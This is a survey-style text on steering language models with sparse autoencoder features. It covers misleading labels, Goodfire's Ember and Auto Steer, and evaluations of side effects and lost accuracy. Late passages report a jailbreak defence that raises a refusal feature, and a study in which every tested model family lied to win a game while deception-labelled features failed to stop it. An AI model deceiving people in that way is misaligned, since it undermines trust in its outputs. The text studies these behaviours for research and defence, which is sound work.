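The paper takes its title from the "references to coffee" feature in layer 29, which was active on the token "coff" and so on coffins as well as coffee. Steering it down made the model avoid the word "coffin" and write "casket". The Morocco feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it up could make the model mention either the country or the word "morning". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active on a camera's exposure setting, and steering it down removed the word "exposure" from a text about photography too.

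In each case the label was misleading, but the words that activated the feature were a good guide to what changed when the researchers steered it. Someone who had read enough activating text to notice the coffins could have predicted the casket. Durmus and colleagues found a more serious problem in Claude, where steering had effects that the activating texts gave no reason to expect. Misleading labels are still a problem for users of Neuronpedia, who search for features by label.

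Other labels left out the role of context. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active on whatever followed "cup of" or "drank", including poison, but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Another coffee feature was active on "Africa" in a phrase about coffee from Africa but not in one about zebras.

Labels were no better for telling neighbouring features apart. Across all layers, the researchers found more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee. Three of these, in different layers, had the same label but behaved differently. Layer 18 had five coffee features, so the researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and checked which feature responded most. The intended feature responded most to only two of the five lists. The test put the drinks feature at a slight disadvantage, because that feature needs a phrase like "cup of" and was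 given isolated words such as "Merlot". Even so, a user choosing among these five features by label would be close to guessing.

Some features had activations that no label could explain. One that supposedly detects discussion of climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens. Others activated very strongly on the marker that opens every text. A layer 20 feature for monetary values reached 156 on that marker, far above its values on ordinary words. Steering it still made the text mention money, though somewhat erratically.

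Strengths given as multiples of the maximum activation would be meaningless for such a feature. Five times its maximum of 156 is 780, while Louapre's measurements suggest that a typical activation at layer 20 has a norm of about 20. Anyone who uses Anthropic's scale on Llama has to exclude the opening marker when recording the maximum.

### Steering that missed

In a few cases, the steering itself went wrong. The pigeon feature never made the model mention pigeons. The tennis feature produced text about soccer at a coefficient of 1 and about tennis only at 2. The feature for the health effects of coffee worked at 5, but the text digressed to tea at 6 and its grammar had deteriorated by 8.

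The soccer result may be due to chance. At a temperature of 0.5, the program picks tokens partly at random. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but a slight change in the probabilities can still change which sport the model names. Steering too weak to produce tennis could easily replace baseball with soccer by accident. Running each setting with a few dozen seeds would show whether the feature favours soccer at low strength. The pigeon result is harder to attribute to chance, because the model named the same wrong bird at three strengths.

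Ronge and colleagues also tried steering at different layers. Features in the middle layers seemed to work best, while steering early layers tended to make the output chaotic and steering late layers had little effect. They judged this from reading outputs and did not measure it systematically. Like Durmus and colleagues with Claude, they found a usable range of strengths, but its position varied by feature, and some features had no visible effect below a strength of 10. They point out that the range in the Claude study is only the range in which the model keeps its general abilities, which it would also keep if a feature had no effect at all.

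The researchers say that they lacked the resources for a representative survey, so they looked for counterexamples. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a cause for concern in a method meant for safety. That is fair if someone proposes to rely on a feature to keep a model from doing harm. But the failures were hand-picked, as Anthropic's successes were, so they don't show how often steering fails. The researchers advise focusing mainly on measuring what happens when someone steers a feature, rather than on what the feature represents, much as regulators approve a drug on evidence about patients without a full account of how it works.

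### How much of the demo did they reproduce?

In both studies, steering with an SAE feature worked on Llama, but the strength needed careful adjustment. Raising it by roughly 40 to 60% could ruin a good answer. The studies used different SAEs and different kinds of prompt, so their agreement adds some support to these findings. Jørgensen and Hansen's less successful attempt on the same model is a reason for caution.

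The mechanism behind Golden Gate Claude therefore isn't unique to Claude. It's harder to say whether Louapre reproduced the demo itself, because nobody graded Golden Gate Claude. Its reputation comes from conversations that users and Anthropic chose to publish, and a judge would probably have given the pretzel recipe a poor score too. Louapre's averages include every bad answer to 400 prompts, so comparing them with the published conversations favors Claude.

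If his model really was worse, the reason is unclear because he changed the model, its size, the SAE and the landmark all at once. Testing a single concept also can't show how often the method works. The Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and coffee are concrete things with distinctive names, and the researchers picked each one because its feature looked clear. A stronger replication would draw concepts at random, steer them in a small and a large Llama with SAEs trained the same way, and grade every answer.

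## What did Goodfire sell as feature steering, and what became of it?

Goodfire tried to turn feature steering into a product for software developers. It put a demo online in September 2024 and opened a hosted service called Ember that December. A few weeks later it released the SAEs behind Ember for anyone to download. In February 2026 it marked the demo and the service as deprecated, meaning that users should stop relying on them because support has ended or soon will.

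### The research preview

Goodfire released the demo on 25 September 2024. It was a chat window for Llama 3 8B in which users could turn features up and down. The program suggested features, so users didn't have to search for them by label. For each token the model had written, it estimated how much a slight change in each feature's value would raise or lower that token's score relative to the average score of all tokens. It then added up these estimates over the whole text and offered the user the features with the largest totals. This is a sensible way to avoid relying on misleading labels, since it chooses features by their estimated effect on the output. But the estimates are only reliable for slight changes, while steering usually changes features by large amounts.

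Users could set a feature to any value between its maximum activation and the negative of that maximum. Otherwise, Goodfire used much the same procedure as Templeton and colleagues, including the step that adds back whatever the SAE did not capture.

When Goodfire's staff steered large numbers of features, they found that some worked reliably, while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. They guess that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer catches only part of them. They usually needed one feature to turn a behaviour on, but often needed several to turn it off. The SAE tended to contain near-duplicates of the same feature, and later layers may also restore a feature that steering has removed.

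Goodfire got its best features for steering by training its SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. When its staff mixed in web text and other sources, they got more varied features, many with clear meanings, but these seemed much less suitable for steering. The staff conjecture, from impressions rather than measurements, that a feature becomes interpretable earlier in training than it becomes useful for steering. If they are right, this would help explain why Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between interpretability and steering on Gemma.

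### What an Ember customer could do

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024 with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The company ran the models on its own servers, and customers controlled them with a few lines of Python. Early users included the Japanese internet company Rakuten and two organisations that test AI systems for safety problems, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

Customers began by finding features. A search function, documented in Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, compared a phrase such as "formal writing style" with the features' labels and returned the closest matches. Another function took two sets of conversations, such as greetings in ordinary and pirate speech, and returned the features that best told them apart. Customers could also look up which features were active on each token of a conversation.

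The customer then gave each chosen feature a number. An example in Goodfire's documentation sets formal writing to 0.5 and casual writing to −0.3. The values typically lay between −1 and 1, but the documentation doesn't define the unit. In the research preview, values could range from the negative of a feature's maximum activation up to that maximum, so 1 may have meant the maximum activation in Ember too. An early version of Goodfire's code contains two kinds of edit, "nudge" and "pin", which sound like addition and clamping.

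Customers could also set rules that took effect when a feature's activation passed a threshold. One example turns a pirate feature up to 0.5 whenever a whale feature rises above 0.3, and another stops the model mid-answer if a feature for inappropriate content exceeds 0.8. Durmus and colleagues had suggested conditional edits like these for Claude but had not tried them.

Goodfire called a finished set of edits a variant, and customers could save it as a small text file. The code in Goodfire's *Quickstart* shows that the customer's program sent the edits to Goodfire's server with each request. A saved variant therefore contained instructions for changing Llama, not the model itself, and was useless without a server that could carry them out.

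For customers who didn't want to choose features themselves, there was Auto Steer. They described a behaviour in words, such as "be funny", and the program did the rest. Goodfire's *Auto Steer* lists four steps:

1. Generate examples of text with the behaviour and without it.
2. Find the features that best distinguish the two groups.
3. Determine a value for each of those features.
4. Return the features and values as a set of edits.

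Goodfire calls the values optimal but doesn't explain there how the program found them. Like a contrast vector, Auto Steer started from a chosen concept and two groups of examples, but it returned a short list of labelled features, so a customer could read the list and remove anything that looked wrong.

### The case for steering over prompting

Goodfire made its case for feature steering on 20 November 2024 in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. It presented steering as an addition to prompting, for developers who had spent hours rewriting a prompt and found that each change broke something else. It described prompting as an indirect way to activate certain features, and steering as a way to set them directly. A developer can also adjust a feature's strength gradually, and so could use one prompt for ten groups of customers with different tastes, changing only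 the feature settings for each. Unlike fine-tuning, steering needs no training data, and trying a new setting takes no longer than trying a new prompt. Goodfire conceded that developers should use fine-tuning to teach a model new facts.

The evidence was a chart and a screenshot. The chart shows the average length of the model's answers at different strengths of steering for conciseness. It supports the claim that steering gives gradual control, but not the claim that prompting can't, which would require a comparison with prompts that ask for 50, 100 or 200 words. It also doesn't show whether the shorter answers still contained what the user needed. The screenshot shows one answer from "Conscious Llama", a version of the model that Goodfire had steered with several features to make it engage with questions about consciousness.

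The Ember announcement also described a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Goodfire's staff set up a condition that turned up a refusal feature when the model detected a jailbreak, then tried it on jailbreak prompts from a public set called StrongREJECT. They reported that the model became drastically more robust with no effect on performance, speed or cost. Whether performance held up depends on how often harmless requests triggered the condition, and the announcement doesn't give that rate. A third demonstration used the values of three features, without steering, to classify the sentiment of financial texts with 75% accuracy.

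### The pirate test

Goodfire was more open about side effects in a technical post from the same year, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Its researchers asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising one feature for pirate speech. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 100 for being coherent and sounding like a pirate.

| Strength | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech appeared |
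| About 0.5 | The style changed completely and the score rose sharply |
| 0.6 | Most facts were right, but not the size of the galaxy |
| 1 | Many facts were wrong, with modest magnitudes and nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim was wrong, and the score was still high |

Claude, the judge, gave a high score at 1.4 because it was grading coherence and style, and fluent pirate speech can meet both criteria even when its claims are false. Goodfire's researchers assume that telling the judge to check facts would fix this problem. They warn that there may be other undiscovered problems, so they still want people to read the outputs.

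The tests on Gemma and the Eiffel Tower Llama didn't measure accuracy, because none of AxBench's three grades covers it. A steered answer could get full marks in either test even if every fact in it was false.

The pirate feature had a very narrow usable range if the answers also had to be accurate. The pirate style appeared at a strength of about 0.5, and the first factual error the researchers mention came at 0.6, well within the range that Goodfire's documentation gives as typical. The researchers didn't know how steering damages the model's recall. They describe only one feature and one question, so the thresholds may not apply to others.

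### Removed features and the open release

Goodfire withheld from its customers about 30% of the features in the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% in the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, which never become active, so they don't show how many features the company considered harmful or whether the smaller model had more of them. The harmful content that concerned it was mostly graphic descriptions of crimes, which it traced to the chatbot conversations used for training.

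McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* says the company also removed features for explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. These precautions were reasonable for a public service, but without special access, nobody could use Ember to repeat the more alarming experiments on Claude, such as those with the features for hatred and scam emails.

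Goodfire wrote in the same technical post that, in its experience, the best SAEs for steering are narrower and sparser than the ones people usually train, meaning that they have fewer features and that fewer of them are active at once. It expected wider SAEs to be better for classification. It gave no measurements, and Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference on Gemma. Even if Goodfire is right about width, narrower SAEs have a drawback for anyone hoping to build another Golden Gate Claude, because Templeton and colleagues found that only a large SAE has separate features for rare concepts.

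On 10 January 2025, Goodfire released both SAEs publicly. According to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the SAE for the 8B model reads layer 19 and has an average of 91 features active per token, while the one for the 70B model reads layer 50 and has an average of 121. Goodfire had evaluated steering with the SAEs by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet score answers from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as melancholy, anxiety and talking like a pirate, but the announcement didn't include the scores. Goodfire left the features it considered toxic out of the download for the 70B model. It referred users to Ember for the feature labels.

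### An outside test of Auto Steer

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer at its default strength on both of Ember's models. They used 171 questions, three from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and asked the model to reason step by step before choosing an answer. At the same time, they tried to make it show one of 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise, empathetic or misleading. They compared Auto Steer with an unsteered model, with a prompt that named the behaviour, and with the prompt and Auto Steer together. GPT-4o-mini graded behaviour and coherence on scales with a maximum of 5.

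| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompted | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompted | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the model's behaviour more than prompting did, which is surprising because prompting worked much better than steering in AxBench. But the prompts here had little effect, raising the behaviour grade by only 0.02 points on the larger model. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance, but a prompt that barely changes the output will also barely affect coherence and accuracy. A fairer comparison would have used a more forceful prompt, such as the instructions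 that Wu and colleagues had a language model write for each concept.

The damage from Auto Steer is much better established. Compared with no steering, it lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points on the smaller model and about 12 on the larger one. The losses depended heavily on the target behaviour. On the smaller model, accuracy stayed near 61% for concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers but fell to about 32% for humorous ones. Steering towards "educational and accessible" gave the lowest accuracy, 24.7%, although that tone ought to suit an exam question. Random guessing would score about 25%, because MMLU questions have four options.

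Some of the lost accuracy may come from missing answers. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the tag that marks the final answer, and incoherent responses often lacked it. Counting missing and wrong answers separately would show how often the model reasoned its way to a wrong answer and how often it produced incoherent text.

Their results also suggest that a low coherence grade is a warning sign of factual errors, though a response with a high grade can still be wrong, as the pirate test had already shown. Responses graded near 1 for coherence were right 30 to 35% of the time, and those graded 5 were right 70 to 90% of the time. Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3.

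The study's main weakness is that it tested only the default steering strength. Ember's customers could lower the strength, which might have preserved more accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the default may have harmed the smaller model more than the larger one. The default is still a fair test of what a new customer would have got.

Sprejer had run a smaller version of the test as a week-long project in January 2025, described in *Mind the Coherence Gap*. It covered ten behaviours and used mostly open-ended prompts, such as asking for a story about a cat. Auto Steer lowered coherence by only about 0.6 points, and prompting changed the model's behaviour at least as much as Auto Steer. The two tests used different prompts and grading scales, and Goodfire updated its software after the first, so it is hard to say why their results on behaviour differ.

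The earlier project also included a method that the later paper dropped. Llama 3.3 70B picked three of the ten features that Ember's search returned for a behaviour and chose their strengths. On the larger model, this beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, so part of the damage may have come from the features and values that Auto Steer chose rather than from steering itself. A typical failure was repetition, as with the Eiffel Tower Llama. When steered to be more creative, the model got stuck repeating words such as "ideas" and "creative" instead of writing a story about a magical forest.

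### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Other researchers used Ember in experiments. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) examined whether a model that claims to be conscious is just playing a role. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. While doing this, they steered features labeled as related to deception and roleplay to values between −0.6 and 0.6, the range where they say Goodfire's features are most stable.

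Turning these features down made the claims more common, when it should have made them rarer if they were roleplay. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with two to four of the features turned down together, and in 16% with them turned up. The six features that the paper shows one at a time had similar effects, even though Goodfire had found that suppressing a behaviour often took several features. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role when it denies being conscious. The steering produced no claims of consciousness after control prompts, such as one about the history of the Roman Empire, so it doesn't simply make the model say yes.

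They then tested whether the features affect honesty in general, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. Average truthfulness was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. An unsteered score would show whether turning them down raised truthfulness, turning them up lowered it, or both. Turning them up may have made the model less truthful by damaging its recall, as the pirate feature did at 0.6, without making it more inclined to deceive. Steering random features equally hard, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would show how much of the change was related to deception.

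The interpretation also depends on the labels, which there is reason to doubt. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) had models play a game in which lying helped them win, and all the model families they tested lied. Features labelled as being about deception were rarely active during the lying, and steering more than 100 of them failed to prevent it. They used SAEs for Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Gemma, and call their findings preliminary. But if a feature labelled "deception" mostly responds to text about deception, such as spy stories, the effect on claims of consciousness may have little to do with whether the model is being honest.

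### After February 2026

Goodfire announced the end of the demo and the API in a one-sentence notice at the top of its older posts, and gave no reason there. Its work had broadened well before then. In April 2025 it added a note to the Ember announcement, describing the Llama tools as an early application of what had become a general platform for interpreting AI models. It also released SAEs for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that R1 seemed qualitatively different from ordinary language models and that steering it required new insights. In October 2025 Goodfire described its production work at Rakuten, where it used SAEs to detect personal information, which involves reading features rather than steering them.

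Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), a podcast from the same month as the notice, put Goodfire's latest funding round at $150 million and its valuation at $1.25 billion. By July 2026, Goodfire was advertising Silico, a platform for designing AI models. The company promised that customers could see what a model has learned, find undesired behaviour and make "targeted interventions". The short description doesn't specify whether these interventions include steering features while a model runs.

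Research that relied on Ember is now harder to repeat, but it's still possible because the SAEs are public. Anyone with enough hardware can add the same directions to the same models. Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes of memory for the model alone, at two bytes for each of its 70 billion parameters.

Neuronpedia lets users do this without the hardware. It added the model and Goodfire's SAE in November 2025, three months before the notice, and enabled steering on the 22nd, as it reported in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. The SAE's page, *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf*, was still online in July 2026. Unlike Ember's documentation, Neuronpedia's *Steering* makes clear that the service uses additive steering. Signed-in users can also steer with their own vectors.

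Berg and colleagues describe the same operation, so someone could repeat their experiment on Neuronpedia. But without Ember's conversion rule, nobody can be sure what strength on another service corresponds to Ember's 0.6. A researcher could instead try a range of strengths and check whether the claims of consciousness still rise and fall in the same pattern. Neuronpedia also has its own automatically written labels, so matching the features by number would be safer than matching them by description.

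The Auto Steer results are harder to repeat. Sprejer and colleagues published their code, but it depended on Goodfire's service to choose the features and values, and Goodfire's four-step outline isn't detailed enough to rebuild that part exactly. In their paper, published the same month as the notice, Sprejer and colleagues recommended varying the steering strength next. Doing that will require the original edits, if someone saved them, or a substitute for Auto Steer.

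## Why does steering one feature change other things, and can that be foreseen?

Steering often changes more than the user wanted. Raising Claude's pro-life feature changed its answers on immigration, the Eiffel Tower Llama got stuck repeating itself, and the pirate feature caused Llama to make astronomy errors. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The feature's direction may overlap with others. The later layers may mishandle an activation unlike any that occurred in training. The feature may represent an operation, such as copying a word, as well as a subject. The label may describe the text that activates the feature rather than what the feature does. All four could apply at once, and some have much better evidence than others.

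### Overlapping directions

Because feature directions overlap slightly, steering one also moves its neighbours. How much this matters depends on the later layers. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the change in a later feature j, for a small push, as

Δu_j ≈ α (g_j · d)

Here d is the direction of the steered feature, α is the steering strength, and g_j is the gradient of feature j, the direction in which moving the activation raises j fastest. Feature j hardly changes if d is at right angles to g_j, but if d lies partly along the gradients of fifty later features, all fifty change.

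To test whether overlap predicts side effects, Duan measured how crowded each feature is, meaning its average absolute cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours. Duan then steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many later features moved. In GPT-2-small, a small OpenAI model from 2019, steering more crowded features tended to move more of the later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, crowded features had less consistent effects, but the geometry of the directions predicted almost nothing about how many other features moved. Crowding wasn't the best predictor in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. Geometry did help in Llama, though perhaps partly because the directions in Llama Scope differ in length, and steering along a longer direction pushes the model harder.

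*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on tests unrelated to the concept, but these gains disappeared or became losses when the direction was reversed. If steering merely disturbed the model, it should do harm in both directions, so this looks more like a link between concepts. The evidence applies to steering in general, not specifically to SAE features.

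### Does the size of the push do the damage?

The later layers learned to process ordinary activations, and strong steering gives them unusual ones. If that alone caused the damage, changes of the same size would be about equally harmful in every direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this on Qwen with six prompts, three about the model's interests and three practical ones, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe. They compared steering one feature down, steering three features down together at half the coefficient, and adding random directions. Each method made the activation about 1.5 times as long and turned it by about 50 degrees.

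The three features were labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Turning down any one at the lower coefficient left the recipe intact. Turning down all three produced a "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", which was laid out like a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of the content. Such placeholder codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, never produced them in 360 answers, though they did other damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think that the model can use the other two features to make up for losing one, but can't make up for losing all three.

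On Gemma 2 2B, turning up three features together ruined 58% of the answers to practical prompts, while steering by the same amount in random directions ruined under 2%. So the direction matters when several features change at once.

For a single feature, the case is weaker. Steering Qwen hard with one feature reduced the variety of its vocabulary to about 65% of normal, and so did steering it with a random direction of the same size. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) compares several ways of choosing a steering vector. With all of them, the model's predictions of text began to get noticeably worse at a strength of about 40. Scores on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, mostly held up below 50 and fell above it. Size probably sets a rough limit on how hard a model can be steered in any direction, and the direction probably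 affects what gets worse.

### A month feature that writes years

Labels based on activating text can mislead even when they are accurate. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) found a way to list what a feature changes without consulting its label. They applied it to every feature in a 16,384-feature SAE at layer 12 of the base version of Gemma 2 2B.

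1. Steer the model with the feature and have it write 896 passages of 32 tokens each.
2. Run the passages back through the model up to layer 12 and use the SAE to record which features are active.
3. Do the same with text from the unsteered model.
4. Subtract each feature's average value in the unsteered text from its average in the steered text.

This measures changes in the model's output, not in its later layers. One feature seemed to be active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. It was in fact active only on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Steering with another feature, which was active on the word "say", raised a feature for "hello". The wedding feature behaved as its label suggests, raising itself and a feature for wedding invitations by similar amounts.

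Chalnev and colleagues call the month feature a cherry-picked example, so it shows that such mismatches exist but not that they are common. It also suggests how they arise. A feature that is active on one token may help the model predict the next one, so anyone who names the feature after the first token will expect steering to produce the wrong word.

Some effects would be hard to foresee from any label. Steering the month feature had its largest effect on a feature that has no clear subject and is active on 45% of tokens. That feature rose more than three times as much as any other.

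The effect of steering can also change with its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give a cleaner example in Gemma than the disclaimer feature in Qwen. The Gemma feature was labelled as AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Without steering, 97% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Steering the feature down to −200 reduced this to 61%, but it also raised the share of answers written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%, although the label didn't refer to this. The vocabulary was as varied as usual and 89% of the answers passed a strict check for repetition, so the model hadn't broken down.

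### Steering towards an effect

Having measured effects, Chalnev and colleagues tried to run the measurement backwards and find a vector that produces a chosen effect. They recorded the effects of 50,000 steering vectors taken from a larger SAE at the same layer. For each vector they chose the strength that raised the model's prediction error by a fixed amount, so that sensitive directions got a weaker push. They then fitted a linear rule:

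ŷ = xM + b

The steering vector is x, and ŷ is the predicted change in each of the 16,384 features. The column M_j holds the weights that connect the steering vector to feature j, and b holds the changes that occur whatever the vector. To raise feature j, they used

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

and rescaled the result to length 1. The second term is meant to cancel the changes that steering causes in general. They call the method SAE-targeted steering, or SAE-TS.

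They tested it on nine topics by having the model continue the words "I think". GPT-4o-mini graded the text for topic and coherence, and they multiplied the two grades to get a score between 0 and 1. The table gives each method's score at its best strength.

| Topic | Contrast vector | SAE feature | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Weddings | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Love | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
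| Conspiracy | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Christianity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| French | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Anger | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Wanting to die | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

SAE-TS scored almost three times as high as the plain features on average, and also came first on eight of the nine topics with Gemma 2 9B. Unlike Golden Gate Claude, which kept mentioning the bridge, the model never mentioned London when steered with the London feature, even at high strengths.

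It is less certain that SAE-TS reduces side effects, because the coherence grade was the only check on them. Part of that grade may also be an artefact. Steering with the second term alone raised coherence from 0.64 to 0.72 and filled the text with proper nouns, and the researchers suspect that the judge may give such text higher grades. They also solved the linear rule for the vector that should raise the target and change nothing else, but it did worse than SAE-TS on every topic, scoring 0.05 for London. They suggest that SAE-TS accounts for side effects indirectly, because they steered less strongly with the most disruptive vectors when collecting the data. But most of the gain could come from raising the target more reliably.

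### One feature, many contexts

Steering also assumes that a feature does roughly the same thing wherever the program applies it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues doubt this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), because some features seem to support an operation. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. They call such features pointer-like, and use the term value-like for features tied to a fixed piece of knowledge, such as which country a city is in.

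They looked for both kinds in Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, using three SAEs of different designs with about 65,000 features each. The pointer-like features came from copying, labelling, applying a made-up rule and translating, four tasks in which the prompt supplies the pattern. The value-like ones came from questions about which country a city is in. They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. If the feature always does the same thing, these changes should all point the same way.

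| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like features | Value-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 | 25 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Scattered | 74 | 2,589 |
| Other patterns | 0 | 26 |
| No pattern could be assigned | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total with enough data | 239 | 10,632 |

Across the three SAEs combined, only about 1% of the pointer-like features and 0.2% of the value-like ones had a single consistent effect. Value-like features were more orderly, but their effects still usually spread over several directions. For instance, removing the feature for France might favour another country in one sentence and another language in the next.

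Hoang and colleagues found that removing nine of the pointer-like features at once cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. A model can therefore depend heavily on a feature that provides no fixed direction for steering.

More than half the features in the table fit no pattern, so the shares depend on how the researchers defined the patterns. A bigger limitation is that they removed features at their natural strength and never amplified any. Strong amplification adds much the same vector everywhere and may overwhelm the context, which would fit the way Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers to almost anything. The finding probably applies more to weak steering and to switching features off than to demos like Golden Gate Claude.

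### Forecasting side effects

If side effects differ so much between features, it would help to know in advance which ones will behave. That was the aim of Duan's study, which used two measures. Stability is how consistent a feature's effect is across contexts:

S = average over contexts of |cos(Δℓᵢ, Δℓ̄)|

Δℓᵢ is the change in the scores for all possible next tokens in context i, and Δℓ̄ is the average of those changes. A value of 1 means that the effect always lies along the same line. Collateral spread is how much else moves for a given effect:

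C = (number of later features that change by more than 0.05) / (size of the change in token scores)

Both numbers in the fraction are averages over contexts, and the count covers a fixed panel of later features that are often active.

Duan then tried to predict both measures from statistics that can be computed without steering. These statistics describe the geometry of the feature's direction, how often and how strongly the feature is active, which other features are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction promotes particular tokens. A regression fitted to some of the 300 features ranked the rest from clean to messy. Duan then steered 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking on new text. The table shows the main result for each model.

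| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy | Where the forecast held |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 | Stability only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 and 0.21 | 0.43 and 0.45 | Collateral spread only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.28 | Collateral spread only |

The Llama result is the most useful because the clean group had about a quarter less collateral spread for the same size of effect. In Gemma the reduction was only 4%, and a slight difference in effect size between the groups may explain some of that reduction. The forecast for stability failed in both larger models.

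The best single predictor also changed from model to model. When Duan replaced the Llama SAEs with ones four times as large, the statistics still predicted side effects, but picking clean features now improved stability instead of reducing collateral spread, and did so less reliably. Forecasting side effects for a new model or SAE would probably require steering a few hundred features first to fit the regression, which is some of the work the forecast is meant to save.

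A more serious limit is that Duan added each feature's direction just once, at α = 1. Chalnev and colleagues, steering the same Gemma model at the same layer, got their best results for London at a strength of 100. The approximation behind Duan's method holds only when the added vector is small, and in GPT-2 the advantage in collateral spread had already faded at α = 2. These results don't show whether a feature with few side effects at α = 1 still has few when someone steers it strongly enough to change what the model writes.

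Stability was low in Gemma and Llama, at around 0.2, meaning that the same push had rather different effects in different contexts. This fits what Hoang and colleagues found by removing features.

### How much ability do open models lose?

Apart from the tests of Goodfire's Auto Steer, only a few studies have measured how steering with SAE features affects an open model's general ability. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test on Gemma 3 12B that steered three candidate reasoning features, one at a time and at a single strength. It gives scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

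| Feature steered | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The AIME percentages fit a set of 30 problems, so the fall from 26.7% to 20% may mean only two fewer correct answers. The GPQA losses are too large to dismiss. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Feature 578 did little harm at the same strength, which again suggests that the harm depends on the steering direction.

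*AbsTopK* (2025) describes a similar trade-off on Qwen and Gemma. Steering with conventional SAEs made the models safer on HarmBench, a test of whether a model goes along with harmful requests, but lowered their MMLU scores. *YaPO* (2026), however, reports that steering a model towards particular cultures left its MMLU scores close to their unsteered level in every language tested. But the steering vectors were trained on examples and combined many SAE features, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of turning up a single feature.

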